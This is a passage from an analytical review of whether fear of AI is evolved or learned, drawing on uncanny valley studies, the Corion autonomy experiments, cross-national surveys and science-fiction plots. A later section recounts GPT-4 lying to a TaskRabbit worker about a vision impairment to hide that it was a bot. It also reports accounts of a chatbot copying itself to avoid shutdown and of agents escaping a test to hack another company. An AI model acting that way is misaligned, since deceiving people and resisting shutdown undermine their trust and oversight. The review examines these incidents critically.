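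Even if monkeys reliably showed the dip, they could have learned it, though not from robot films. The monkeys in these experiments had lived with other monkeys and knew what a normal face looks like, and none of them saw a robot.

### Infants and older children

Lewkowicz and Ghazanfar found the effect in human infants at 12 months but not at 6, 8 or 10 months. Infants have seen many faces by 12 months, so the timing fits an explanation based on familiarity, but it also fits an inherited reaction that takes a year to develop.

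Children's own reports suggest that this unease starts much later. Brink and colleagues tested 240 children and teenagers aged 3 to 18, most of them visitors to a natural history museum. Each child watched a 16-second video of a robot called Kaspar moving its head. Half saw its humanlike face, and half saw it from behind, with only wires and electrical parts visible. The experimenters asked whether the robot was nice or creepy, and whether it made the child feel weird or happy. They subtracted each child's ratings of Nao, a friendlier-looking robot, to allow for differences in how children used the scale.

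Children younger than about nine found Kaspar's face and its wires about equally creepy. Older children found the face creepier, and the gap was wider among teenagers. The youngest children seemed to understand the questions. In a separate check with 20 three-year-olds, 95% correctly picked out a creepy toy and 85% picked out one that would make them feel weird.

Brink and colleagues fitted a gradual trend across all the ages, and the difference first became statistically significant at age nine. The estimated effect was 0.13 at age eight, 0.18 at nine and 0.55 at sixteen, so nine should not be taken as a sudden turning point. A larger study might have detected the difference at a younger age.

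The experimenters also asked the children whether the robot could think for itself, choose to move, and feel pain, fear or hunger. Among the younger children, those who credited the robot with more of a mind found it less creepy. The link was strong at age four, weaker at nine, and no longer significant after that. Young children may like the idea of a robot that thinks and feels, while older children have learned that machines are not supposed to. But the results are correlations, so a child might also credit a robot with feelings because she already likes it.

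Brink and colleagues conclude that children acquire the uncanny valley response as they grow up. They count this against an innate cause, which they say should affect even the youngest children. That goes a little too far, since wariness of heights, which also develops late, suggests that an innate cause can take time to show its effects. Their results do count against a reaction that is ready from the start and needs no experience.

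The researchers measured different things in infants and children, so the results don't necessarily conflict, even though a 12-month-old seems to show an effect that a six-year-old lacks. An infant may look less at an odd face because she notices that something is wrong with it, or because she prefers a more familiar one. She need not feel uneasy in either case, and LoBue and Adolph's standard for fear requires more than a change in looking. A child who calls a robot creepy is judging how it makes her feel, and her judgement may draw on what she believes about robots.

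The simplest explanation for these results is that infants learn to notice when a face is wrong during their first year, but learn to find this creepy in a robot much later. A six-year-old could then see that Kaspar's face is odd and still think the robot is nice. Researchers could test this by showing the same robots to children of different ages, recording where they look and asking how they feel.

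### Getting used to a robot

If people learn part of the unease, they might also lose it with practice. Złotowski and colleagues had students in Japan meet a robot three times in about an hour, and analysed results from 58 of them. Some met Geminoid HI-2, an android copy of a real man. The experimenters gave it a childlike voice and jerky movements to make sure it was eerie. Others met Robovie R2, which has a head and hands but is plainly a machine. After a short conversation, the students had two mock job interviews in which the robot was either encouraging or rude.

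Average eeriness fell slightly, from 3.25 after the first meeting to 3.11 after the third on a five-point scale, but the statistical evidence for this change is weak (p = 0.08). The drop was about the same for both robots, so the android remained the eerier of the two. A word-sorting test meant to pick up automatic associations showed no change. Students liked Robovie considerably more when it was encouraging, but the android's manner made no significant difference to how much they liked it.

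An hour is too short to show how people would react to such a machine after living with it for years. Strait and colleagues suspect that experience would make little difference, because people's existing attitudes to robots did not predict their aversion in the photograph experiment. But attitudes are a poor measure of how much time people have spent with robots. Brink and colleagues think the uncanny valley may one day disappear if children grow up with humanlike robots and come to expect them to have minds. Researchers could test both predictions by following children who have such a robot at home or at school.

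### Machines without faces

Nearly all of this evidence concerns how machines look. *Uncanny Valley in Conversation* notes that researchers have mostly treated human likeness as a matter of outward appearance. A system that communicates only in text has no face to look ill, no mismatched features and no jerky movements. Yet concern about AI rose sharply in the Pew surveys in the months after ChatGPT appeared, and most people knew that system as text on a screen. This suggests that unease at appearance is not the main source of the fear of AI. If it were, people should worry about androids and be fairly calm about chatbots.

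Even when an AI system has a face, its eeriness may not affect people's opinion of it much. *Human-like, Animal-like, or Object-like* describes a test of virtual doctors powered by a large language model, the technology behind chatbots. People found the humanlike doctor moderately eerie. Those who found it eerier rated its competence and their emotional connection with it slightly lower, but the differences were small enough to be due to chance.

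The uncanny valley can help explain why some people dislike a particular android, or a picture of one, but it cannot by itself explain a fear of machine intelligence. An engineer could remove the unease by giving the robot a less human face, and its software would be just as capable and dangerous. The explanation based on beliefs about minds is the easiest to extend to a chatbot, because people can credit a machine with thoughts and feelings without seeing a face.

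## Threat from machines that seem to decide for themselves

A machine can seem to have plans even if it has no face. A robot vacuum cleaner that turns away from the stairs seems to have decided not to go down them, and a chatbot that suggests a new topic can seem bored with the old one. If such machines frighten people, the fear probably develops in several steps.

People first have to notice an agent, something that acts by itself. Cognitive scientists who study religion have proposed that people notice agents too readily, which would be the smoke-detector principle applied to minds. This proposal explains why people jump at a creaking floorboard better than it explains a lasting fear, since most people soon decide that it was only the floorboard.

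People who notice an agent also tend to credit it with a mind. Pauketat, Shank and colleagues (2026), in *Mental Models of Autonomy and Sentience Shape Reactions to AI*, cite an experiment in which people who watched unidentified figures pursue goals on a screen credited them with more capacity to feel. An agent with a mind presumably wants something, and how dangerous it is depends largely on what that is. (Critics who say that people project human motives onto machines think the mistake happens here.)

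Finally, people may decide whether the agent is one of them. Pauketat and colleagues cite research in which people treated AI systems as an outgroup, a group they don't belong to. They also mention "clankers", an insult for robots and AIs that has spread online.

These steps need not lead to fear, since someone who believes her robot dog has feelings may grow fond of it instead. The main experiments each test one or two of the steps, so the full sequence remains a hypothesis.

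### Agency and experience

Psychologists who study mind perception ask what kinds of mind people see in things, whether or not those things have minds. *Feeling robots and human zombies* (Gray and Wegner, 2012) uses two dimensions of perceived mind. Agency is the capacity to plan, act and exercise self-control. Experience is the capacity to sense and to feel things such as pain or fear. People think that adult humans have a great deal of both, and that machines have some agency but almost no experience.

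Other researchers prefer one dimension or three, and three best fitted the answers in Pauketat and colleagues' experiments. But using two dimensions is helpful here because the capacities to feel and to plan could disturb people for different reasons. A machine that suffers might seem unnatural but not dangerous, while one that plans might seem dangerous even if it feels nothing.

In the experiments on threat, researchers use "autonomy" to mean more than agency. A chess program plans its moves, but it cannot decide to do something else. An autonomous machine could choose its own goals and might stop doing what its owner wanted.

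### Machines that seem to feel

Gray and Wegner suspected that humanlike robots are creepy because their faces suggest that they can feel. They showed 120 people in Cambridge, Massachusetts, a 12-second video of a robot called Kaspar, showing either its face or its wiring. Brink and colleagues later showed children the same two views. On a five-point scale, average unease was 1.77 for the face and 1.32 for the wiring. People who saw the face also thought Kaspar was somewhat more able to feel pain and fear, but no more able to plan.

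The next experiment left out the face, because a face changes many things at once. Forty-five people read about a supercomputer. In one version it was like a normal computer but much more powerful, in another it could plan ahead and act independently, and in the third it could feel hunger, fear and other emotions. Average unease was 1.22 for the powerful computer, 1.36 for the one that could plan and act independently, and 3.27 for the one that could feel emotions.

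In the last experiment, 44 people read about a man. An ordinary man scored 1.88 for unease, a man who could not plan or set goals scored 1.98, and a man who could not feel pain, pleasure or fear scored 2.88. Gray and Wegner conclude that people expect humans to feel and machines not to, and that exceptions to either expectation are unnerving. If they are right, the unease comes more from a broken expectation than from any harm the computer or the man might do.

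These groups were small, and the experimenters who showed the Kaspar videos knew which version each person was seeing. Appel, Izydorczyk and colleagues (2020) found a similar order in online experiments about a new generation of robots. Robots that could feel were the eeriest, but robots that could plan and control themselves were still eerier than mere tools.

*Venturing into the uncanny valley of mind* (Stein and Ohler, 2017) tested whether people's reactions to displays of emotion depend on who or what they believe is behind them. In virtual reality, 92 people watched two characters have an emotional conversation. According to ZME Science's *Uncanny valley of the mind*, the characters talked about the exhausting heat, and the woman complained about having too little free time and about a friend who was late. Everyone saw the same recording, but the experimenters varied whether people believed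 that humans or a computer controlled the characters, and whether they believed that the characters followed a script or acted for themselves.

People found the scene significantly eerier when they thought the characters were autonomous AIs. They did not rate those characters as more humanlike or more attractive, so appearance cannot explain the difference. This may be because a human wrote the scripted line of sympathy, while an autonomous program would have to produce the sympathy itself. Stein and Ohler suggest that such programs may threaten people's belief that humans are special.

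The most recent of these experiments, *Uncanny Valley in Conversation*, tested what happens when a chatbot talks about its own feelings. 193 Korean students had a short scripted session with an AI counsellor called Cure, choosing their replies from prepared buttons. Cure's picture showed either a human woman or a faceless device. Cure either gave plain facts, recounted a painful experience that someone else had described to it, or claimed to have had the experience itself and described its distress.

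| Cure's appearance | Plain facts | Someone else's experience | Its own distress |
|---|---|---|---|
| Faceless device | 3.25 | 4.21 | 3.45 |
| Human woman | 2.90 | 3.35 | 4.11 |

The figures show how close students felt to Cure on a seven-point scale. Students felt closer to the faceless Cure when it told someone else's story, but most of that gain disappeared when it described its own distress. They felt closer to the human-looking Cure when it described its own distress. Students did not find the distress more inappropriate in either case, so bad manners are unlikely to explain the difference.

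This is weak evidence of unease, because the researchers did not measure eeriness or discomfort, and the faceless Cure that described its distress did no worse than the one that only gave facts. The researchers also excluded 21 people from the highest-scoring group, which heard someone else's story from the faceless Cure, after a suspicious burst of similar responses. The exclusion may have been right, but the rise and fall depends on that group.

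### Machines that act without orders

Creepiness and threat are different reactions, and autonomy seems to matter more for threat. In *Can we control it?*, Złotowski, Yogeeswaran and Bartneck (2017) showed Americans a video of robots performing tasks. They told some viewers that the robots were autonomous and could disregard human commands, and told others that the robots could only follow commands.

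Viewers of the autonomous robots saw robots in general as more of a realistic threat (to jobs, resources and safety) and more of an identity threat (to human identity and distinctiveness). They also had a more negative attitude to robots and opposed robotics research more. Statistically, both kinds of threat helped to account for these attitudes, and realistic threat was often the stronger of the two.

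The worry about identity also appears outside the United States. Ferrari and colleagues describe a study in which 900 Japanese people commented on videos of humanlike robots in everyday life. Many feared that people would use the robots for evil, or that the robots would threaten human relations and identity.

The American experiment, however, combined autonomy with disobedience. A robot can choose its own route across a room and still stop when told to. Viewers may have minded the disobedience more than the autonomy, and it is reasonable to worry about a machine that ignores an order to stop.

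*The influence of robot autonomy on sense of control and trust* describes games in which players told a robot which box to collect for points, and some robots could disobey. Players generally trusted a robot whose disobedience got them a better result more than one whose disobedience made no difference, though this did not hold when the robot was unreliable at preventing losses. So people may tolerate a machine that overrules them if they can see that it is acting in their interest. This fits the idea that people react to what an agent seems to want, and not simply to its independence.

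### The Corion experiments

Pauketat and colleagues tried to separate autonomy from sentience, which they define as the capacity to sense and feel. Stories about AI usually combine the two, so a person who fears a film robot could be reacting to either. After three pilot studies, they ran four experiments with 2,702 American adults and registered their hypotheses in advance. All participants read about Corion, an imaginary "smart artificial assistant" that does calculations, solves problems, and finds and summarises information.

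In Experiment 1, half the readers learned that Corion could turn itself on "at any time" and act completely independently. In one example, a breeze cools the room, and Corion turns itself on, drops its calculations and reads about wind and heat instead. The other readers learned that Corion could do none of this and stayed off until someone needed a calculation. Everyone then read that Corion's boss had blamed it for a mistake and made it work overtime.

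Readers rated the autonomous Corion's autonomy at 75 on a scale from 0 to 100 and the other Corion's at 12, so the description had worked. They also judged the autonomous Corion much more capable of feeling, although the text had not mentioned feelings.

The readers then rated statements about AI in general, such as whether robots and AIs may harm future generations. Those who had read about the autonomous Corion gave higher ratings for harm, by about half a point on a seven-point scale (d = 0.28), even though it had done nothing more harmful than read about the weather. Here d is the difference between the two averages in standard deviations, and psychologists usually call 0.2 small. If you picked one reader from each group at random, the one who had read about the autonomous Corion would give the higher harm rating roughly 58% of the time, compared with 50% if there were no effect.

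Experiment 2 used the same procedure but varied sentience. In the sentient version, the Corion felt intense pleasure at the cool breeze and stayed content for a long time afterwards. Sentience also raised perceived harm (d = 0.32), but readers inferred that a Corion with feelings was also fairly autonomous, so the experiment could not show whether sentience or autonomy had worried them.

Experiments 3 and 4 solved this by telling every reader about both capacities, in all four combinations. Autonomy still raised perceived harm, but sentience no longer had a clear effect. This suggests that much of sentience's effect in Experiment 2 came from readers inferring autonomy. Pauketat and colleagues mention another possibility, that the news had changed after the release of ChatGPT.

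| Experiment | Readers | Effect of autonomy on perceived harm | Effect of sentience on perceived harm | Support for bans on advanced AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 254 | Raised it (d = 0.28) | Not varied | No clear effect |
| 2 | 256 | Not varied | Raised it (d = 0.32) | Sentience raised it |
| 3 | 741 | Raised it (d about 0.24) | No clear effect | Sentience lowered it |
| 4 | 1,451 | Raised it (d about 0.11) | No clear effect | No clear effect |

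The last two values for autonomy were converted from the variance statistics that Pauketat and colleagues report. The effect was smallest in the largest experiment. An effect of 0.11 means that if one reader of each version were picked at random, the reader of the autonomous version would give the higher rating only about 53% of the time.

It is also not certain that autonomy is more threatening than sentience. In Experiment 4, the effect of autonomy was just significant (p = 0.043) and the effect of sentience was not (p = 0.230), but a difference like this can easily arise by chance. Experiment 3 shows a much clearer contrast between the two. Pauketat and colleagues acknowledge that readers may also have found it hard to picture a machine that feels but never acts for itself.

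Their meta-analysis pools 42 effects from the four experiments and finds an average effect of 0.90 for sentience and 0.70 for autonomy. Only six of the 42 concern perceived harm. Sentience strongly influenced some of the others, such as how much readers thought Corion had a mind and whether they thought AIs deserve fair treatment. The averages therefore show that sentience changed readers' overall view of AI more than autonomy did, but they don't show that it frightened readers more.

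Autonomy never clearly changed support for bans. In Experiment 1, people who saw more harm also tended to favour bans more (a correlation of 0.51). If the extra concern caused by autonomy had increased support for bans in that proportion, the increase would have been about 0.14 standard deviations. The observed increase was 0.12, which is too small to distinguish from zero with 254 people. But in Experiment 4, with 1,451 people, the effect was almost exactly zero, so any increase must be very small.

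The wording of the questions may explain part of this, because one question about bans asked about "AI-enhanced humans", who have little to do with an assistant that reads about the weather. Złotowski and his co-authors, who did find more opposition to robotics research, had shown people robots that moved and could disobey. People can also worry about a technology and still not want it banned.

### Whether intelligence itself is frightening

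Corion did the same kinds of work in every version, so a longer list of skills did not cause the extra worry. Similarly, a computer that was simply much more powerful than usual hardly troubled Gray and Wegner's readers. Both results suggest that people can calmly accept a very capable machine if it does not seem to have feelings or goals of its own.

These experiments do not prove that intelligence is irrelevant, since none of them compared a clever machine with a stupid one. Readers may also have assumed that a Corion that chooses its own reading is cleverer than one that waits for instructions. Pauketat and colleagues cite an experiment by Stein and others in which people found a complex AI eerie with or without a humanlike body, but found a simple algorithm eerie only if it had such a body. In another experiment they cite, an AI that could both think and feel was scarier than one that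 could do only one of these.

People who see a crow solve a puzzle are more often charmed than alarmed, which suggests that intelligence in another species is not frightening in itself. But a crow's intelligence gives it very little power over people. It cannot take their jobs or copy itself, and nobody expects the next generation of crows to be much cleverer.

Animals may also threaten human distinctiveness less than machines do. Pauketat and colleagues discuss research on traits that people consider essential to being human, which found that nonhumans posed more of a threat to traits regarded as uniquely human, such as autonomy and wisdom, than to traits people share with chimpanzees and chickens, such as pain. A machine that reasons and makes its own choices might therefore threaten human uniqueness in a way that a suffering chimpanzee does not.

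The extraterrestrials of popular films are a poor test for the opposite reason. They are usually intelligent, independent, foreign and heavily armed, so someone who fears them could be reacting to any of these traits. The suspicion of aliens that the 2017 Quillette essay cited could therefore come from a fear of weapons or a fear of capable minds. A better experiment would describe an ape, an alien and a computer at the same levels of intelligence, and vary whether humans could stop them. If people fear intelligence itself, the cleverer version of each should worry them even when humans are firmly in control.

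### When people want the machine to decide

People who worry about autonomous AI may still let machines make some of their decisions. Psychologists use "algorithm aversion" to mean reluctance to rely on a machine's judgement, and "algorithm appreciation" to mean a preference for a machine's judgement over a person's. The same person can show both, depending on what the machine is deciding.

Chanseau (2019) asked people about a household robot that could do four tasks either automatically or with more human direction. People felt more in control when they directed the robot, but still preferred it to carry biscuits automatically. They did not want it to choose the date of a doctor's appointment, the most critical of the tasks, because they felt this treated them like children. They objected to a loss of standing, and fear of a dangerous mind does not explain that objection well.

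People's answers also depend on how a question describes the machine. Pauketat and colleagues cite research in which people trusted automated decisions more when thinking about a particular field, such as justice or public health, than when thinking about "AI" in general. Surveys that cover only AI in general may therefore make people seem warier than they would be about a specific tool.

In *Robocalypse?*, 163 German students read about a robot called VIVA, described as having either high or low autonomy. Those who read about the more autonomous robot felt more conflicted about it, although they did not report more conflicting thoughts and feelings. The difference in how conflicted they felt was no longer significant in a further analysis with statistical controls.

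People seem to ask what the decision is about, whether they could overrule it and whether the machine has served them well before, much as they would ask about a new colleague or a doctor. A general dread of machines that make decisions would not easily explain these results.

### What a written description can show about evolution

Pauketat and colleagues randomly assigned readers to the different versions of Corion, so the description itself very probably caused the difference in their answers. It is much harder to say why. An inherited alarm at unknown agents, a childhood of watching robot films, or brief but sensible thought about a machine that stops working whenever it chooses would each raise ratings of harm.

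The participants were American adults, who had had decades to pick up ideas about robots from stories. The experiments therefore meet none of the four tests for an evolved fear, since they did not include young children or other species, or measure how fast people learn the fear. Comparable studies in Germany, Japan and Korea add more countries, but people there could have learned the fear from the same films.

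A rating on a screen is also not a direct measure of fear. The experimenters did not measure readers' heart rates or whether they would have avoided a real Corion. An evolved alarm should be quick and hard to suppress, but these readers had time to study a list of facts and think before answering. Some may have guessed what the experimenters expected, since a question about harm follows naturally from a page about a machine that nobody controls.

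Written descriptions may also exaggerate some effects. *Uncanny Valley in Conversation* cites an analysis of earlier experiments in which telling people that a machine could feel made almost no difference to how eerie it seemed once they could also see it. The claim may have more influence when people have nothing else to judge by. If so, written descriptions would be a poor guide to how people react to robots, but perhaps a fair guide to how they react to chatbots, which people often know only through text.

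Researchers can now use real AI agents that carry out tasks on people's computers instead of an imaginary assistant. An experimenter could have an agent change a harmless setting, and lead half the participants to believe it was following instructions and the other half to believe it had decided to do so itself. Sweating, heart rate and the time people took to reach for the stop button would show whether the belief alone causes alarm. To show that this alarm is inherited, researchers would still need to run a version for young children with a simpler machine.

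## What stories, culture and experience teach people to fear

If people learn to fear intelligent machines, the fear should depend on what they have seen and heard. It should differ between countries with different films, news and jobs, and between generations that met computers at different ages. It should also change with the news. Spending time with AI should change how people feel about it too, in a direction that depends on how the experience goes.

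### Fear in 20 countries

For *Fears About Artificial Intelligence Across 20 Countries and Six Domains of Application*, Dong, Conway and colleagues surveyed 10,000 people, 500 in each of 20 countries. They asked people to rate from 0 to 100 how afraid they were of AI working as doctors, judges, managers, care workers, religious workers and journalists. Average fear was highest in India, Saudi Arabia and the United States, at above 64, and lowest in Turkey, Japan and China, at below 53.

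To test whether chance could produce such gaps, the researchers created 20 imaginary countries, drawing 500 answers at random from the whole pool for each one. The variance of the imaginary countries' averages ranged from 1.0 to 4.2, depending on the occupation. For the real countries it ranged from 13.2 to 37.1, so the differences are far too large to be due to random sampling.

Differences between countries are still small next to the differences between individuals. An average of 500 answers has one five-hundredth of the variance of the answers themselves, so the spread of the imaginary countries' averages implies that individual answers had a standard deviation of roughly 30 points. The standard deviation of the real countries' averages was about 4 to 6 points. By this rough calculation, the country someone lives in accounts for only a few per cent of the variation in fear.

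People in different countries also found the same jobs worrying. AI judges ranked as the most or second most worrying in all 20 countries, and AI journalists as the least or second least worrying in 17.

Dong and colleagues think people fear AI in a job when it seems to lack the qualities the job needs. Participants rated how much each job requires eight traits, such as warmth, fairness and imagination, and how much of each trait AI could have "at its full potential". If someone thinks a judge needs 90 points of fairness and AI could reach only 70, AI falls short on fairness. The researchers counted how many of the eight traits AI could supply.

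Fear was about one point lower for each trait that AI could supply. The number of such traits explained only 0.4% of the variation in individual answers, but 40% once the researchers averaged the answers by country and occupation. Averaging removes most personal differences, so a weak tendency can look strong. Much of the 40% also reflects that some jobs worry people everywhere. When the researchers allowed for this, the figure fell to 15%.

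Dong and colleagues had registered the individual analysis in advance, but the country analysis was exploratory. China, Japan and Turkey did not follow the expected pattern, and the model underestimated fear of AI judges almost everywhere. The researchers also tested national wealth, religiosity, individualism and several other measures, and none correlated significantly with fear. But with 20 countries, a correlation has to exceed about 0.44 to reach significance, so the survey could have missed weaker influences. None of the measures covered the stories people grew up with.

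### Other questions, other rankings

Larger polls give a different picture of which countries worry. Pew Research Center's *Globally, More People Expect AI to Cause Job Loss Than Growth* (2026) covers 37 countries. In the median country, 37% of adults were more concerned than excited about AI in daily life, and 41% felt both equally. Israel was the only country Pew counted as having more excited people than concerned ones.

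Gallup polled adults in 37 countries, and in 34 of them more adults expressed positive feelings about AI than negative ones (Chalfant, 2026, *Adults worldwide feel more positive on AI, poll finds*). People in Western countries reported high levels of worry (Diego-Rosell, 2026, *AI Optimism Globally Widespread Despite Uneven Use*).

The wording probably explains much of the contrast. A person who finds AI useful but a little worrying could reasonably tell one pollster they feel positive about it and tell another they are equally concerned and excited. Ipsos' *Global Attitudes on AI 2026* (2026) found that excitement and nervousness were almost equally common worldwide, and that the same people often felt both.

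People in richer countries worry somewhat more about AI. In Pew Research Center's *Concerns about AI are especially widespread in high-income countries* (2026), a median of 40% of people across 18 high-income countries were more concerned than excited, compared with 31% across 18 middle-income countries. But a median of 28% in the middle-income countries had heard nothing about AI, compared with 9% in the high-income ones. People who have never heard of AI can't have learned to fear it, so unfamiliarity may explain some of the lower concern in middle-income countries.

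People can expect AI to cause harm without being mostly worried about it. In South Korea, about seven in ten adults expect AI to reduce the number of jobs, among the highest shares anywhere. Yet 61% are equally concerned and excited, and another 21% are mostly excited. A survey that asked only about jobs would make South Koreans look much more afraid than they say they are.

### Is Japan at ease with robots?

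Writers often describe Japan as a country that loves robots, and credit friendly cartoon characters such as Astro Boy or the Shinto belief that objects can have spirits. If this were right, Japan would be a good example of a culture that teaches people not to fear robots.

Some survey results suggest that people in East Asia are less afraid of AI. Japan was among the three least fearful countries in the 20-country survey. Dong and colleagues also cite an earlier poll in which 47% of North Americans worried about harmful AI, compared with 11% of East Asians.

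But an average a little below 53 on a scale from 0 to 100 does not show that people are at ease. Japanese participants in the studies of humanlike robots also reported fear and unease. Pew Research Center's *What do young people around the world think about AI?* (2026) reports that concern has grown among young Japanese adults since 2025.

People in different countries may also use rating scales differently. If Japanese respondents tend to avoid the ends of a scale, their average will look moderate however strongly they feel. Researchers could avoid this problem by using the public data to compare how people in each country rank the six jobs.

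Japanese people seem less afraid of AI than Americans, but cartoons about friendly robots may not be the reason. Turkey and China scored just as low on fear of AI, and Turkey has no comparable tradition of friendly robots. To test whether the cartoons reduce fear, researchers would have to compare Japanese people who grew up watching them to those who did not.

### The rebellion plot

In the most familiar story about artificial beings, they turn on the people who made them. In Mary Shelley's novel *Frankenstein* (1818), a student brings a creature to life and abandons it. Other people reject it too, and it takes revenge on the student by killing people he loves. He starts to make it a mate but destroys her, partly because he fears their descendants would endanger humanity.

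Karel Čapek's play *R.U.R.* (1920) introduced the word "robot", from a Czech word for forced labour. The play is set in a factory that sells artificial workers, and buyers arm some of them as soldiers. After a scientist makes some of the robots more like people, they revolt and kill almost every human.

In later films the rebel is often a computer. In *2001: A Space Odyssey* (1968), HAL starts killing a spaceship's crew when they plan to disconnect it. In *The Terminator* (1984), a military computer network decides that all people are a threat and starts a nuclear war. These computers mostly want to stay switched on, whereas Shelley's creature wanted company and Čapek's robots wanted freedom.

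The stories may draw on fears that have little to do with machines. In an article that Melanie Mitchell described to Quanta Magazine, the science-fiction writer Ted Chiang argues that the single-minded machine resembles a large corporation, which pursues profit regardless of the damage. *R.U.R.* fits this comparison well, since its company keeps selling robots while the danger grows.

Rebellious machines in stories combine feelings, goals and independence, the features that made people uneasy in the experiments on perceived minds. Storytellers may have taught audiences to fear these features, or they may have learned by trial and error what already frightened audiences, so the plot's success doesn't show that it created the fear. Wilson, Rauwolf and Bryson note in *Evolutionary Psychology and Artificial Intelligence* that people pass on information more readily when it arouses emotion. A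 frightening plot would then outlast a dull one, even if both were equally far-fetched.

Wilson and colleagues think that stories shape opinion. According to the theory they use, people make sense of unfamiliar things through the stories their culture already tells, so television shows such as *Black Mirror* fill the gaps in public understanding of AI. They cite a 2017 study by Liang and Lee, which found that exposure to science fiction predicted fear of AI even after accounting for demographic differences.

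A correlation between watching films about dangerous machines and fearing AI doesn't show that the films cause the fear. People who already worry about machines may choose these films, and people who like frightening stories may also tend to worry more in general. An experiment could avoid this problem by randomly assigning people to watch a film about a robot uprising or an equally frightening one about a shark, then measuring their fear of AI the next day and again after several months.

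The Corion experiments come fairly close to testing whether stories make people fear machines, because the experimenters decided who read which version of a fictional text. Reading about an independent machine made a small difference to readers' answers. They answered immediately after reading, so the experiments cannot show whether such effects add up to a large one over a childhood of watching robot films, or wear off.

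### How the captcha story changed

Most people have not read the reports of tests on AI systems, so they rely on retellings. Yuval Noah Harari's story of GPT-4 and the captcha, a puzzle meant to keep out robots, shows how much a retelling can change the original. *The TaskRabbit example*, by the Alignment Research Center, which ran the test, reproduces much of the original record.

The researchers wanted to learn what slightly better models might be able to do, so they helped GPT-4 when it got stuck on something that seemed trivial. They told it that it could not solve captchas and that its task was to hire a human to open an account with 2Captcha, which solves them for a fee. They gave it a login for TaskRabbit (a site where people hire others for small jobs), the false name Mary Brown, and a debit card with $250 on it. GPT-4 wrote commands such as "click on Send", and a researcher carried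 them out in a browser.

The worker opened the account. But when GPT-4 tried to log in, it encountered another captcha and proposed giving it to a second copy of itself. The researcher replaced this proposal with a sentence saying that the worker knew how to solve captchas. GPT-4 then asked the worker for help, and the worker jokingly asked whether it was a robot. GPT-4 wrote in its reasoning that it should not reveal that it was a robot and should make up an excuse. It told the worker that it had a vision impairment.

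The version that Harari told on television is simpler.

| Part of the story | The test record | Harari's version |
|---|---|---|
| The idea of hiring someone | Researchers set it as the task | GPT-4 thought of it after failing a captcha test |
| Asking the worker to solve a captcha | GPT-4 asked after a researcher rewrote its reasoning | GPT-4 asked without help |
| The lie about eyesight | GPT-4 wrote it | GPT-4 wrote it |
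| The result | The answer came too late and the login failed | The worker was fooled and solved the puzzle |

Harari's version closely followed the one in the system card, the document that OpenAI published about GPT-4. According to Quanta Magazine, the card's version left out the researchers' prompts and help. Cox, reporting for Vice, quoted the start of the card's description, in which the model "messages a TaskRabbit worker to get them to solve a CAPTCHA for it". By that point in the test, the researchers had already done most of the planning. The blog post *Modern-day Ghost Stories* quotes another writer who called the episode perhaps the most frightening behaviour that OpenAI had disclosed.

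Critics of the story also simplify it. The Quanta essay explains the lie as a likely string of words, since the internet is full of complaints about captchas from people with poor eyesight. It does not mention that GPT-4 had first written that it should not reveal that it was a robot. Quanta corrected the essay four days after publication because the first version misdescribed how humans had guided the model.

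Geoffrey Hinton told a similar story to a London audience in July 2025. He said that a chatbot facing replacement had copied itself to another server, and that it "really doesn't want to be shut down". The Quanta essay describes transcripts in which researchers ordered the chatbot to promote renewable energy at all costs and gave it a company email explaining the coming shutdown and how the chatbot might copy itself. Hinton told the magazine that he had relied on a paragraph in a system card from the AI company Anthropic.

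In both cases the model did something worth knowing about. GPT-4 deceived a person without being told to lie, though the false name had already set it up to pose as a human. But the retellings left out the help and instructions the models had received, which made tests of their abilities sound like evidence of their goals. Someone who hears only the short version may draw a sensible conclusion from bad information.

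### Why young adults have become more worried

Fear of AI can also change quickly within a country, and at different rates across age groups. Pew Research Center's *Young adults in the U.S. are increasingly wary of AI* (2026) found that most of the rise in concern since 2021 among Americans aged 30 and over came in the first two years, while concern among younger adults has kept rising. Anadolu Agency's *Young Americans increasingly wary of AI* (2026) puts the share of younger adults who were concerned at 31% in 2021, 39% in 2024 and 55% in 2026.

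Concern rose even faster in Sweden. Between 2025 and 2026, the share of people who were concerned rose from 24% to 45% among adults under 35, and from 36% to 43% among those aged 50 and over. Something in young Swedes' lives or in the news they follow must have changed.

Worry about work may be one reason young people have grown more afraid of AI. In 2024, 61% of Americans under 30 expected AI to reduce the number of jobs, and in 2026, 73% did. Someone about to look for a first job has more reason to worry about this than someone about to retire. But something else, such as a run of bad news about AI, could have increased both their fear and their expectation of job losses, and the surveys cannot show which explanation is right.

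Young people are not always more worried than older people. In 15 of the 37 countries that Pew Research Center surveyed, people aged 50 and over were more likely than people under 35 to be mainly concerned about AI. If growing up with computers had a fixed effect on fear, the age pattern should be more consistent across countries.

### Whether familiarity reduces fear

In many countries, people who have heard a lot about AI feel better about it than people who have heard less. In Germany, 26% of those who have heard a lot are more concerned than excited, compared with 41% of those who have heard little or nothing.

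Comparing countries gives the opposite result. In the typical high-income country, 50% of people have heard a lot about AI, compared with 27% in the typical middle-income country, and people in high-income countries are more concerned. In the United States, concern has also risen sharply since 2022, while the share of people who have heard a lot about AI has nearly doubled, according to Pew Research Center's *Who has heard or read a lot about AI* (2026).

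These results are compatible, because the people who seek out information about AI may be those who already like it. A German enthusiast might read about new models every week while her worried neighbour avoids the subject. Alarming news could then make them both more concerned, with the enthusiast still less worried than her neighbour.

Awareness of AI affects different worries differently. Someone can grow fond of a chatbot and also become more convinced that it will take her job. In about half of the countries that Pew Research Center surveyed, people who had heard a lot about AI were more likely to expect job losses, partly because those who had heard less more often said they were unsure.

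To find out whether using AI lowers people's fear of it, researchers could give a random half of a group of non-users an AI assistant for six months and question everyone before and after. It might also matter whether people use AI before or after they hear disturbing stories about it. If calm early experience protects people, as it protected the monkeys that first saw a relaxed companion near a snake, someone who has used a chatbot for a year before hearing a disturbing story about it should react less than someone who hears the story first.

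### Polls before and after the incidents of summer 2026

Two news stories in the summer of 2026 created a natural test of whether news makes people more afraid. OpenAI revealed that its AI agents had escaped a controlled test and hacked into another company's systems. In September, a researcher at Anthropic publicly resigned and warned that AI could wipe out humanity.

Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), published on September 30, found that 53% of Americans thought AI would do more harm than good in their daily lives. The pollsters call this "little changed" from their poll of March 30.

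In a September Reuters/Ipsos poll of 1,277 respondents, 39% of Americans thought AI was having a negative impact on society, according to The Straits Times' *Three in four Americans say AI firms not doing enough*. That was up from 36% in August and the highest share since Reuters/Ipsos began asking in March. If the August poll was about the same size, chance alone could easily produce a three-point difference.

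In the same poll, 69% said they had followed reports that major AI companies were calling for a slowdown. But many may have already made up their minds in 2023, when concern rose quickly, so that new incidents only confirmed what they thought. The Quinnipiac question is also a poor measure of this fear, because an attack on a distant company may not affect anyone's daily life.

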